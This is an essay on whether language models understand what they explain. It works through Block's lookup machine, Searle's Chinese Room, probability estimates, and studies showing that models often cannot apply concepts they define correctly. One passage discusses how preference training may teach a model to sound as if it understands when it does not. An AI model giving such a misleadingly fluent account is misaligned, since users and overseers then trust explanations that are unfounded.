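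Cycling is a skill, and someone might doubt that it involves understanding. The philosopher Peter Lipton gave a better example in *Understanding without Explanation* (2009). He never properly understood why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky until he saw it demonstrated in a planetarium. The Earth overtakes an outer planet, which then seems to drift backwards, like a slow car seen from a faster one. Lipton argued that understanding consists of the benefits that explanations bring, such as knowledge of causes, and that people can also get these from a model or an image. Someone who learns this way may be unable to explain what they have understood.

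Michael Strevens replied in *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013) that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. By an explanation he means the facts that account for the event, whether or not anyone states them. On this view, a visitor who leaves the planetarium with the right picture of the orbits has grasped the explanation but can't express it. Lipton and Strevens disagree about what understanding is, but both allow that a student can understand why something happens without being able to put it into words.

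A failed explanation can be weak evidence that a student doesn't understand, even when a good one would be strong evidence that the student does. In the invented example about the seasons, 90% of the students who understood explained well, and so did 5% of those who didn't, so a failure would lower the teacher's confidence that a student understands from 0.5 to about 0.10. If the subject is hard to put into words and only half of those who understand it explain it well, a failure lowers that confidence only to about 0.34, but a good explanation still raises it to 0.91. A teacher can also test understanding in another way, such as asking the student to draw the orbits or predict when Mars will next seem to turn back.

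### "People confabulate too"

The people with the swapped photographs confabulated, meaning they gave a false account in good faith. Language models also give false accounts of how they reached their answers, and some critics take this as a sign that the models do not understand what they are talking about. A common defence is that people confabulate too, and nobody concludes from this that people understand nothing.

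The defence succeeds against that criticism. Nisbett and Wilson retell a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said the solution came to him with an image of monkeys swinging from trees. He may well have had that image, but he left out the hint that probably prompted it. He still understood why the weighted cord would swing within reach. A false or incomplete account of how someone reached an answer therefore does not show that they fail to understand the subject, and holding models to a stricter rule would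 be unfair.

But the defence only removes an objection and gives no reason to think that a model understands. People credit the professor with understanding because he solved the problem and could presumably have said what would happen with a longer cord or a lighter weight. They would need the same kind of evidence to credit a model with understanding.

The studies of stockings, faces and jam also provide little evidence about the explanations that teachers rely on. They concern people's accounts of their own preferences, which a listener can hardly check without a hidden experiment. When a student explains why London is cold in January, the teacher can compare the explanation with the facts about the Earth and the Sun, and then ask about Sydney. If the student can now use the reason, it doesn't matter that she first remembered the answer from a quiz and worked out the reason later. The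 cases of Benny and the graduate students are a more serious warning, because their mistakes were about the subject itself, and a teacher who asked only one question could have missed them.

Students seldom explain a subject well without understanding it. People do misreport their own reasons, such as why they chose a jam, but even if models did so equally often, that would not show that good explanations without understanding are also rare in models. A model's explanation of a subject could therefore still be weaker evidence of understanding than a student's.

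Anyone who excuses a model's false accounts of its reasoning because people give them too has accepted that the model may be wrong about how it reached an answer. They can't then cite its description of careful reasoning as proof that it reasoned carefully.

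## What changes when the process behind the answer is unknown?

A teacher can't see what goes on in a student's head, but knows a good deal about what could go on there. For example, no student could memorise a reply to every question an examiner might ask, although the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could.

### Ned Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) began by making Turing's test harder, because he thought human judges were too easy to fool. ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, looked for key words and gave stock replies, so a sentence containing "father" might get the response "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removed the judge and considered the view that a system is intelligent if it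 can reply sensibly to anything someone might type. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

He then described a machine that has this ability for one hour but, he argued, has no intelligence:

1. English has a finite number of words, and two people can type only so many of them in an hour. The number of possible one-hour conversations is therefore finite, though enormous.
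2. A team of programmers lists all the conversations in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The programmers record the list on tape and give it to the machine.
4. The examiner types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
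5. The examiner types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

Suppose an examiner asks this machine why London is cold in January, then whether Sydney is too, and then what the seasons would be like on a planet whose axis did not tilt. The tape holds a conversation with these questions and good answers. An examiner can use follow-up questions to catch a student who has memorised a revision card, but not this machine, because its programmers wrote a reply to every follow-up question in advance.

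Block said the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once. The man copies the first grandmaster's move on the second board, waits for the reply, and plays that reply on the first board. Someone watching only one board would take him for a genius. Block added in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come about by a cosmic accident, without any programmers, since it would still only match sentences.

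### What the machine proves

Block's example supports the logical point that answering well does not prove that a system understands, because two systems could give the same answers to every question while only one of them understood. So premise 3 of the student argument, that like evidence deserves like verdicts, can lead to a false conclusion even when the two transcripts are identical, because it also matters how the answers came about. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disagrees. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, is the reason it lacks intelligence.

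The example proves nothing about machines that anyone could build, because the tape would be too long. Block estimated its size by supposing that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Even much shorter conversations make the tape too long. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers conversations of only 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ of these, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

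Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also thought a smaller version might be feasible. It could use the 850 words of Basic English and combine a small number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. It would not have to be perfect, because people in a long test get bored and misread questions too. But he accepted that these shortcuts only postpone the point where the tape becomes impossibly long.

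A real system that keeps answering new questions well must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Choi gives the example of a rulebook that can answer any multiplication question. It can't list the answers, because there are infinitely many, so it has to contain a method for multiplying. The number of such questions that an examiner could ask in an hour is finite, but a table covering every possible one would still be far too large.

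GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up about 3 × 10¹² bits, far too few for Block's tape. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, also rejects the idea that a language model is a giant lookup table. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, but most of what they write recombines patterns from many sources. A language model is therefore not Block's machine, but this does not show that it understands. It might instead rely on a very large number of shortcuts, each of which works for some questions.

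### Searle's Chinese Room

The best-known argument of this kind is the Chinese Room, from Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters in the rules by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules specify, and passes them back. The people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He has done everything a computer running the program would do, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. The main reply is that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in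 his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say he would then contain a second system that does understand Chinese, but Searle thinks they are assuming what they need to prove.

Block's argument is about a machine that only looks things up, whereas Searle's is about every program. If Searle is right, no examination, however good its questions, could show that running a program is enough for a model to understand. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* (2022), points out that anyone who is certain in advance that models can't understand must conclude, whenever a model passes a test of understanding, that the test was bad. He also complains that Searle never makes clear which mechanism would count as understanding. Searle does say that it would need causal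 powers like those of the brain, but an examiner can't check for these without knowing what they are.

### Learning from other people's explanations

Language models are not like Block's machine, but they also lack some of the limitations that make a student's explanation good evidence. A student has seen few ready-made explanations, and the examiner often knows which ones. A model's training text contains a great many explanations of the seasons, including some about Sydney and very probably some about a planet that doesn't tilt, since teachers like to ask about one. The model could give a good account by reworking these, even if it didn't understand how the tilt affects the temperature. It is therefore more likely than a student to explain something well without understanding it, especially if people often explain the subject. Searching the training text for the model's exact words would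 not rule this out, because a paraphrase can repeat an argument without copying a sentence.

Novel questions remove much of this worry if they are new to the model and not just to the examiner. Examiners can rarely check this, because developers seldom publish their training data, so the safest method is to write new questions. But Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that a familiar puzzle with new names is hardly new, and that it is unclear how different a question has to be to count as new.

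A small change can still make a good test if it changes the answer. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother. When people changed the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash, language models of the time still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. They probably made this mistake because the altered riddle was almost identical to the original, which appeared many times in their training data.

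Students also have limited memories, so they need to look for principles. A model with hundreds of billions of weights has less need for them and might store separate accounts of the seasons, the tides and eclipses without connecting them. This again makes it more likely than a student to give a good explanation without understanding it.

A model can't store everything, and training to predict text also favours working out what is behind the text. Queloz and Beckmann report an argument by Ilya Sutskever, one of the leading developers of today's models, that predicting the murderer's name at the end of a detective story requires some grasp of the motives, the facts and the lies.

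Queloz and Beckmann accept that good prediction requires finding patterns, but ask where those patterns lie. A stenographer could shorten Tycho Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand, which uses only patterns in the notation. Kepler's laws shorten it by describing how the planets move. A model may likewise have found patterns in how people write about planets, in how planets move, or in both.

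Asking for a new position of Venus would distinguish the stenographer from Kepler. One new question is not enough to test a language model, because a large collection of shortcuts will answer some new questions correctly by luck. Correct answers to several questions that differ from one another and from the training text would be much less likely to be luck.

### Training on answers that people like

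Lin stresses that training on the choices of human raters changes the same weights that hold what the model has learned about the world, rather than adding a removable filter on top of the model.

Raters can quickly see whether an explanation is clear and confident, but to see whether it is true, they have to know the subject or look it up. Training on their ratings may therefore sometimes reward explanations that only sound right, and a model may learn to sound as if it understands a subject when it doesn't. But raters prefer true explanations to false ones when they can tell the difference, so the training should also make explanations more accurate. The description of the method doesn't show which effect is larger, but it does give a reason to think that a good impression is weaker evidence of understanding when developers trained the system to make one.

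New questions help with this problem only if the examiner can check the answers. Suppose someone who isn't an engineer asks a model why a newly built footbridge sways. The model may give a fluent but wrong answer, and the questioner may accept it for the same reasons a rater would. A better question is how the bridge will move when a crowd walks across it, because the questioner can check the answer by watching.

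### Opaque understanding

Queloz and Beckmann compare forms of understanding by how simple they are and how well they predict. Newton's laws are simple and predict well. A historian's ideas about why empires fall are fairly simple but predict much less. Opaque understanding predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to put into words. Queloz and Beckmann expect it in systems that mainly have to predict accurately and don't have to earn trust or teach anyone, such as many neural networks and large climate models.

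Examiners usually assume that a person's explanations and actions draw on the same understanding. When a mechanic explains why an engine overheats and then repairs it, both the explanation and the repair normally come from knowing how the engine works. A neural network might use some of what it has learned to predict what an engine will do, and something largely separate to write the kind of paragraph that people write about engines. The paragraph would then be poor evidence about the predictions.

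Language models learn from text in which people have already put their understanding into words, and their further training rewards clear explanations. This training shapes what the models write, but it doesn't necessarily simplify whatever process produces their other answers.

When the process behind an answer is unknown, there is one less reason to expect good explanations and competence to go together. Opacity can also prevent a system that understands from explaining well, though it does not by itself make it easier to explain well without understanding. Novel questions largely avoid these problems because they test competence without relying on the explanation. A correct prediction of how a pendulum clock would run on the Moon counts in a model's favour whether or not the model can explain it.

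### The student calculation with a different number

In the invented example about the seasons, a student who understood had a 0.9 chance of explaining the answer well, compared with 0.05 for a student who didn't understand. The 0.05 depended on facts about students, such as their limited memory, so there is no reason to assume it for a model.

Suppose that the chance is 0.6 for a model, and leave everything else the same:

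likelihood ratio = 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5

A good explanation then raises confidence that the model understands the topic from 0.5 only to 0.6. Suppose the model understands 100 of 200 topics. It explains 90 of those well, but also 60 of the topics it doesn't understand. So 90 of its 150 good explanations, or 0.6, are about topics it understands. The same explanation from a student would have left a teacher nearly certain that the student understood the topic.

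The 0.6 is as invented as the 0.05. Other values give other results:

| Chance of a good account without understanding | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a good account |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |

Asking for more explanations of the same kind may not help much, because a model could have learned them all from accounts of the same topic. If five good explanations were independent evidence, each with a ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio would be about 7.6 and would raise confidence to 0.88. If the model learned all five from such accounts, the later ones would add little evidence beyond the first.

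Much of the disagreement about the student argument is about the starting probability in the first column. Two people who agree on what understanding is can read the same excellent explanation, and one ends up nearly certain while the other is only slightly more confident than before. Searle is an exception because he thinks a program can't produce understanding at all. He starts from a probability of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise.

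Researchers have to measure the right number, for instance by checking how often a model that explains an idea well then fails to use it, because they can't work it out from how models learn. Training on human explanations is a reason to expect a higher number than for students, but not to prefer 0.6 to 0.3. The number probably also varies between models, and between questions that thousands of people have answered and questions that nobody has answered.

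### Nobody observes other people's processes either

A defender of the student argument can object that teachers also judge students by what they say and do, without seeing how they reach their answers, so it seems unfair to ask for more from a model. This objection repeats Turing's demand for consistency, and it is a serious one. Whether it succeeds depends on what justifies people in believing that others have minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* sets out two traditional answers.

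John Stuart Mill gave an argument from analogy in 1865. He wrote that other people have bodies like his and behave as he does when he has thoughts and feelings, so they probably have thoughts and feelings too. Critics object that this generalises from a single case. The philosopher Alec Hyslop defends the argument but warns against assuming that similar behaviour must have similar causes. He thinks it should go from causes to effects. In his version, my mental states come from physical states of my body, and other people have similar physical states, so they probably have similar mental states.

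On Hyslop's version, a teacher has good reason to treat students and models differently, because a student has the same kind of brain as the teacher, while a model resembles the teacher only in the sentences it produces.

The other answer is inference to the best explanation. The philosopher Robert Pargetter holds that we can believe in other minds for the same reason that physicists believe in electrons, because they best explain what we observe. The rival explanations are far-fetched, for example that God controls everyone else like puppets. The argument doesn't require others to resemble oneself, and Pargetter uses it to support belief in the minds of other species. It could therefore support belief in a model's understanding too. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk objects that behaviour isn't enough unless one also draws on what one knows from one's own case.

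Even without Melnyk's objection, inference to the best explanation requires comparing understanding with other possible explanations for a good answer. When a student explains something well and copes with follow-up questions, the main alternative is that the student has memorised all of it, which is hardly believable. When a model explains the seasons well, the alternative is that it learned how people explain the seasons, which is quite believable. The same reasoning can therefore lead to different conclusions about the two.

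Searle accepted that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to attribute a mind to it as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would stop once we could explain its behaviour in some other way. For him, knowing that it ran a program was explanation enough. Every language model runs a program, so knowing this doesn't help us tell a model that has grasped a subject from one that has only picked up the phrases. We would learn more by finding out whether the model had seen the answer before.

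### A strange process need not be an empty one

Some critics say that a language model only predicts the next word and therefore can't understand. Grzankowski and colleagues give two replies. The first is that a model could both predict the next word and understand. A neuroscientist might one day describe a student's answer entirely in terms of neurons, and the student would still have reasoned about the seasons. A system that has to predict what comes after "2 + 2 =" has an arithmetic problem to solve. Learning to predict text may or may not include learning to reason, but the description of the training doesn't rule it out.

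Their other reply is that "it predicts the next word" explains too little. It fits any answer a model could give, right or wrong, so we can't use it to predict which questions the model will fail. The claim that a model understands a subject is more informative, because it implies that the model will cope with other questions about that subject.

They accept that training sometimes explains a model's words well enough to make a mental explanation unnecessary. People describe their feelings throughout the training text, which is plausibly enough to explain why models produce such descriptions. Similarly, thousands of accounts of the London winter in that text could explain why a model gives a good one. They could not so easily explain correct answers to questions nobody had written about. So the critics' objection is a good one only when it points to particular things a model has read, rather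 than just to word prediction.

Block would not have denied understanding to a system just because its process is strange. He imagined Martians who write for human journals and make films that people enjoy. Psychologists then discover that their minds work on quite different principles from ours. He thought it would be chauvinism to conclude that they are not intelligent. His argument rules out only processes as simple as those of his machine, and he admitted that he couldn't say exactly what a richer process needs. Not knowing how a model works should therefore make us less sure that its good explanations come from understanding, but it is not evidence that they don't.

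### When a model explains badly

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a poor explanation or a silly error that a model does not understand. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a model can have an ability and still fail to show it. Earlier language models often miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which a young child can count. But software cuts the word into pieces, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", before the model receives it, so the error is more like a failure to see the letters than a failure to count them.

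People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer two, even though they know Noah built it. They give a familiar answer without checking the question. The models that got the altered surgeon riddle wrong may have done something similar.

A bad explanation is weaker evidence that a model doesn't understand an answer if the model may understand things it can't put into words. Suppose first that a model explains an answer well 90% of the time when it understands it and 60% of the time when it doesn't. If an examiner is initially 50% confident that the model understands, a bad explanation would lower that confidence to 20%, while a good one would raise it only to 60%. Now suppose the model can put its understanding into words only 70% of the time. A bad explanation would then lower the examiner's confidence only to about 43%, and a good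 one would raise it only to about 54%. The examiner would learn very little by asking such a model to explain things, and would do better to test whether it could use what it had explained.

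## Do models that explain a concept correctly also apply it correctly?

People who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. If the same were true of language models, a model's good explanation of a concept would be strong evidence that it could apply the concept. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by asking models to explain a concept or rule and then apply it.

### Keystones and potemkins

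A short exam can show whether a student understands what a haiku is, even though nobody could check the student's opinion of every poem ever written. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single poem can expose the mistake.

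The researchers formalized this idea. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples.

- An interpretation is a function f that gives each text in X the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). One interpretation, c, is correct.
- H is the set of interpretations that people can have. Every member of H except c is a human misunderstanding.
- A keystone is a smallest set of texts S such that, if f is in H and f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, then f = c. A person who gets the whole keystone right must therefore understand the concept.
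- L is the set of interpretations that language models can have. A model has potemkin understanding if its f agrees with c on a keystone but f ≠ c. Each text on which f and c differ is a potemkin.

The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

As an invented example, suppose people only ever have the first three interpretations of "haiku" in this table, and a model has the fourth.

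| Interpretation | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem? | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem with a question mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | No | Yes |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | Yes | No |
| Any three lines | Yes | Yes |
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, but no question marks | No | No |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone because people with either misunderstanding of haikus accept it, and only people who understand haikus reject it. The model also rejects it, so it passes the keystone. But the model then rejects a valid haiku that asks a question, which makes that haiku a potemkin, a case the model gets wrong despite passing the keystone.

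An examination made of keystones is a valid test of models if they misunderstand concepts only in ways that people do. One case of potemkin understanding shows that the keystone is not a valid test of models. People rarely ask whether models meet this condition. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa says that when something speaks like a human and does many of the same tasks, it is natural to think that it must have a humanlike mental model of the world.

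The researchers give a real example from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. It correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in that scheme, it chose words that did not rhyme, and then seemed to recognise this. The researchers say no human would give this combination of answers.

The definition of a potemkin is so strict that a poet who once miscounts the syllables in "fire" does not have the correct interpretation of "haiku". A few errors are therefore weak evidence that a model misunderstands a concept. How often models fail after answering the keystone questions correctly matters much more.

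### Seven models and 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, could apply concepts they had defined correctly. The concepts were 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory, such as Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers treated a correct definition as initial evidence that a model understood the concept. Each model defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

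The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. The potemkin rate measures how often a model failed to use a concept that it had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 27% |
| Generate | Write an example of a technique that involves friendship, uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
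| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The two right-hand columns differ for classifying because the researchers doubled the error rate. A model that tossed a coin would misclassify half of the examples, so doubling makes a rate of 1 mean that a model did no better than chance. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, it gets half of its guesses wrong, and the doubled rate is the share of examples on which it guessed. A rate of 0.55 means that models were wrong on just over a quarter of the examples, not more than half. The doubling makes classifying look like the task that models did worst, although they made the fewest errors on it.

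The student argument depends most on how likely a model is to explain something well without understanding it, and the 94.2% helps to estimate this. Of the 224 definitions, 211 were correct and 13 were not. Suppose the models misunderstood the concept in a quarter of these cases, or 56. Even if all 13 bad definitions came from those 56, the other 43 (77%) would be good definitions of misunderstood concepts. A good definition would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.77 = 1.3. If the models misunderstood the concept in only 22 cases, the ratio could be as high as 2.4.

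The experiment doesn't show how many concepts the models misunderstood, because that depends on how many errors count as a misunderstanding. But unless they misunderstood very few, a correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it understood the concept, since the models almost always defined concepts correctly.

### Models that reject their own answers

A model might misuse a concept because it consistently applies a slightly wrong version of it, or because it treats the concept differently from one occasion to the next. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models, the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an example of the concept. They again doubled the rate of disagreement, so a score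 of 1 is no better than chance.

The average score was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. Scores varied widely, from 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.61 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.64 for GPT-4o.

DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself, but it still misclassified about 23% of the researchers' examples and failed 52% of the editing tasks. Its errors look like those of someone who has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or who disagrees with the examiner about what counts as an example of it.

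The researchers also devised a test that needs no human marking. They took questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five more questions about the same concept, answered them and marked its own answers. It also had to write a subtly wrong version of each answer and mark that.

In one case, Claude correctly said that people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that the two were third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong.

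When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the marking is wrong, and the researchers count both as misunderstanding. They call the resulting rate a lower bound because it misses wrong answers that the model accepts. The rate was 0.62 after doubling, as before, so the models' marks were wrong about 31% of the time. For o3-mini it was 0.66, though that model had almost never contradicted itself about the 32 concepts.

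"Lower bound" is a little too strong. No person checked each question, and the instructions told the model to accept an answer only if its reasoning was completely correct. A model might therefore reject a good answer because the question was ambiguous or one step was loosely worded, and neither would show that it misunderstood the concept.

### How far the potemkin rates can be trusted

A potemkin is by definition a mistake that no person who passed the keystone would make, so the researchers' claim is partly about people. But they did not give the tasks to a human comparison group. Instead, they picked examples to illustrate mistakes that people who understand the concepts would not make.

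Some of the physics graduate students whom Hestenes and colleagues interviewed could state Archimedes' principle without understanding buoyancy, which is a reason to doubt that a definition is a keystone. If people sometimes define a concept correctly and still misunderstand it, then a model that does so may be failing in an ordinary human way. The researchers' results would then not show that models misunderstand concepts in ways people never do, but they would still show that a model's correct definition is a poor guide to whether it can apply the concept.

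Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated longer keystones, in which a model had to define a concept correctly and also classify several examples, and measured how well the models that passed did on ten more questions. Lengthening the keystone improved performance only modestly, so the shortness of the original test does not fully explain the high failure rates.

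Some of the tasks required more than understanding the concept, so a model could understand it and still fail. To generate an example of Pareto optimality (an outcome in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses), a model had to fill in a three-by-three table of payoffs so that it contained exactly the required number of such outcomes, sometimes without repeating any numbers.

For the psychological biases, models classified posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged each post, and their majority view counted as the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it generated and edited examples of biases it had defined correctly, but its potemkin rate was 0.62 when it classified the Reddit posts. It may have missed biases that were clearly there, but sensible people could also disagree about whether a stranger's post shows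 "naive cynicism".

The seven models are also old, dating from 2024 or early 2025, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original tests on 2026 models.

### Coloured grids and newer models

The closest thing to a repeat uses puzzles instead of familiar concepts. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, took 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids, as in Mitchell's earlier experiment. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides solving the puzzle in the usual way, each model had to do five other things with the same rule:

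- write a computer program that carries it out;
- say which of five pairs of grids follow it;
- make a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but they succeeded at all five other tasks on only 21% to 58% of them. Individual models' success rates fell by 25 to 52 percentage points. The team also made 50 new puzzles by hand, and the models passed all five tasks on these only 1% to 8% of the time.

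Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every task. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of five unrelated tasks would pass all five only 33% of the time. To measure how much the variety of tasks added, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tasks, and in 20.2% of trials with the same kind of task repeated five times. Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore came from the model being somewhat unreliable at any one task, and switching between tasks added about five percentage points.

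On the new puzzles, writing the program was the hardest task for every model. Mancoridis and colleagues found the opposite. The models they tested could nearly always state a concept but often failed to use it. The difference may come partly from the marking. A program had to give the right answer on about 300 grids, while a model that worked backwards had to be right on only one. A program also states a rule much more exactly than an English sentence does, and a model can't copy it from a textbook.

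On the 20 puzzles, GPT-5.4 also misapplied rules that it had correctly stated as programs. The researchers tested each program on up to 10,000 more grids, and none failed. But when they gave the model ten fresh sets of tasks for each puzzle, it failed at least one set on 15 of the 20 puzzles. It did each kind of task in a new conversation without seeing its program, so it had to work out the rule from the examples again. Some of its failures may have come from inferring the rule wrongly this time.

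Beger and colleagues also examined cases where a model wrote a correct program but got another task wrong. The wrong answer agreed with the program in only 21% of these cases. They describe this as models contradicting rules they had stated correctly. The figure was almost certain to be low, though, because an answer that agrees with a correct program is normally correct. It suggests that models seldom followed a slightly different rule of their own, but it doesn't measure how often they failed.

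This study has no human comparison group either. The team kept each new puzzle that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve in the usual way, and did not test people on the other five tasks. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort to save money, so they might have done better with more time.

### Good actions with wrong explanations

An explanation can also be worse than the action it comes with. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 tune software in repeated rounds. In each round, the model read measurements, wrote a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose one change from a list and saw the result.

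In one experiment, the model tried to make ten small programs run faster by choosing settings for the compiler, which turns source code into instructions for a processor. In the other, it adjusted the training of a small neural network that classifies pictures. Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if it improved the result, and an explanation as correct if the measurements changed as the hypothesis implied.

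| Experiment | Successful actions | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 72% | 41% |
| Neural network | 60% | 90% |

For one of the small programs, the model proposed a change that it said would reduce cache misses, which happen when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran at most 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%, so the speedup must have come from something else. For the neural network, the model correctly noticed that a change of training method had made training unstable. It then chose a standard remedy, but the network's error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

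Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference depends on how much the model can observe. A processor's counters reveal little about what happens inside it, but programmers have written about speeding up code for decades, so a model can learn advice that works without being able to tell why it worked in a particular case. When a neural network trains badly, the measurements show the problem directly, but the many possible remedies interact.

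This is plausible, but the experiments can't establish it. Chacón Sartori tested only two domains and did not vary how much the model could observe while keeping everything else the same. The domains also differ in other ways, such as the number of changes on the list (12 for the compiler, 24 for the network). The network experiment had ten rounds on one small network, so 60% and 90% may mean just six and nine successes. An appendix describes further compiler tests that varied how many earlier rounds the model could see. The average rate of successful actions in those tests was at most 33%, and Chacón Sartori does not explain why this is so far below 72%.

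The compiler figures still suggest that when a model's advice works, this is only weak evidence that the reason it gave is correct. Whether that reason led the model to its choice is a separate question. The 41% figure may be too low, though, because a correct explanation counted as wrong if it involved something the counters could not measure.

The network figures are less worrying, since someone can understand a problem without knowing how to fix it. Doctors can diagnose diseases they cannot treat. Chacón Sartori replies that a doctor knows when they cannot treat a disease and can refer the patient to someone else, while a model recommends a remedy just as confidently whether or not it will work. That would be an important difference, but the experiments did not measure confidence.

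### Recognising what someone believes and predicting what they will do

A model can also state a fact about a person and then ignore it. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed packet of biscuits that has gone mouldy inside. We can ask whether she knows about the mould, and whether she will pay for the biscuits or complain to the shop. Someone who answers that she doesn't know should also expect her to pay.

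*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three small open models on questions about a person's mental state and on questions that require applying that information. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the mental-state questions correctly, but only 27.5% of those that asked it to predict what the person would do or judge whether the person had acted reasonably.

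Each question had two possible answers, so a model that simply could not use the shopper's ignorance would be expected to guess and score about 50%. Llama scored much lower, so it was favoring the wrong answers. It may have been predicting what the shopper would do if she knew what the reader knows.

The researchers then added a reminder about mental states to the prompt, and Llama's correct predictions of behaviour rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. The model had therefore failed partly because it didn't use information it could supply when asked. But 63.2% is still not far above chance. Showing the model a solved example from a similar story raised its correct predictions to 66.0%, but its correct judgments of whether people had acted reasonably fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

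On the SimpleToM benchmark, all three models were much better at recognising mental states than at applying what they had recognised, with gaps of 21 to 72 percentage points. On another benchmark, OpenToM, the gaps ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero. On DynToM, which tests how well models track changing mental states, Qwen-2.5-7B did 7.3 points better on the application questions than on the recognition questions.

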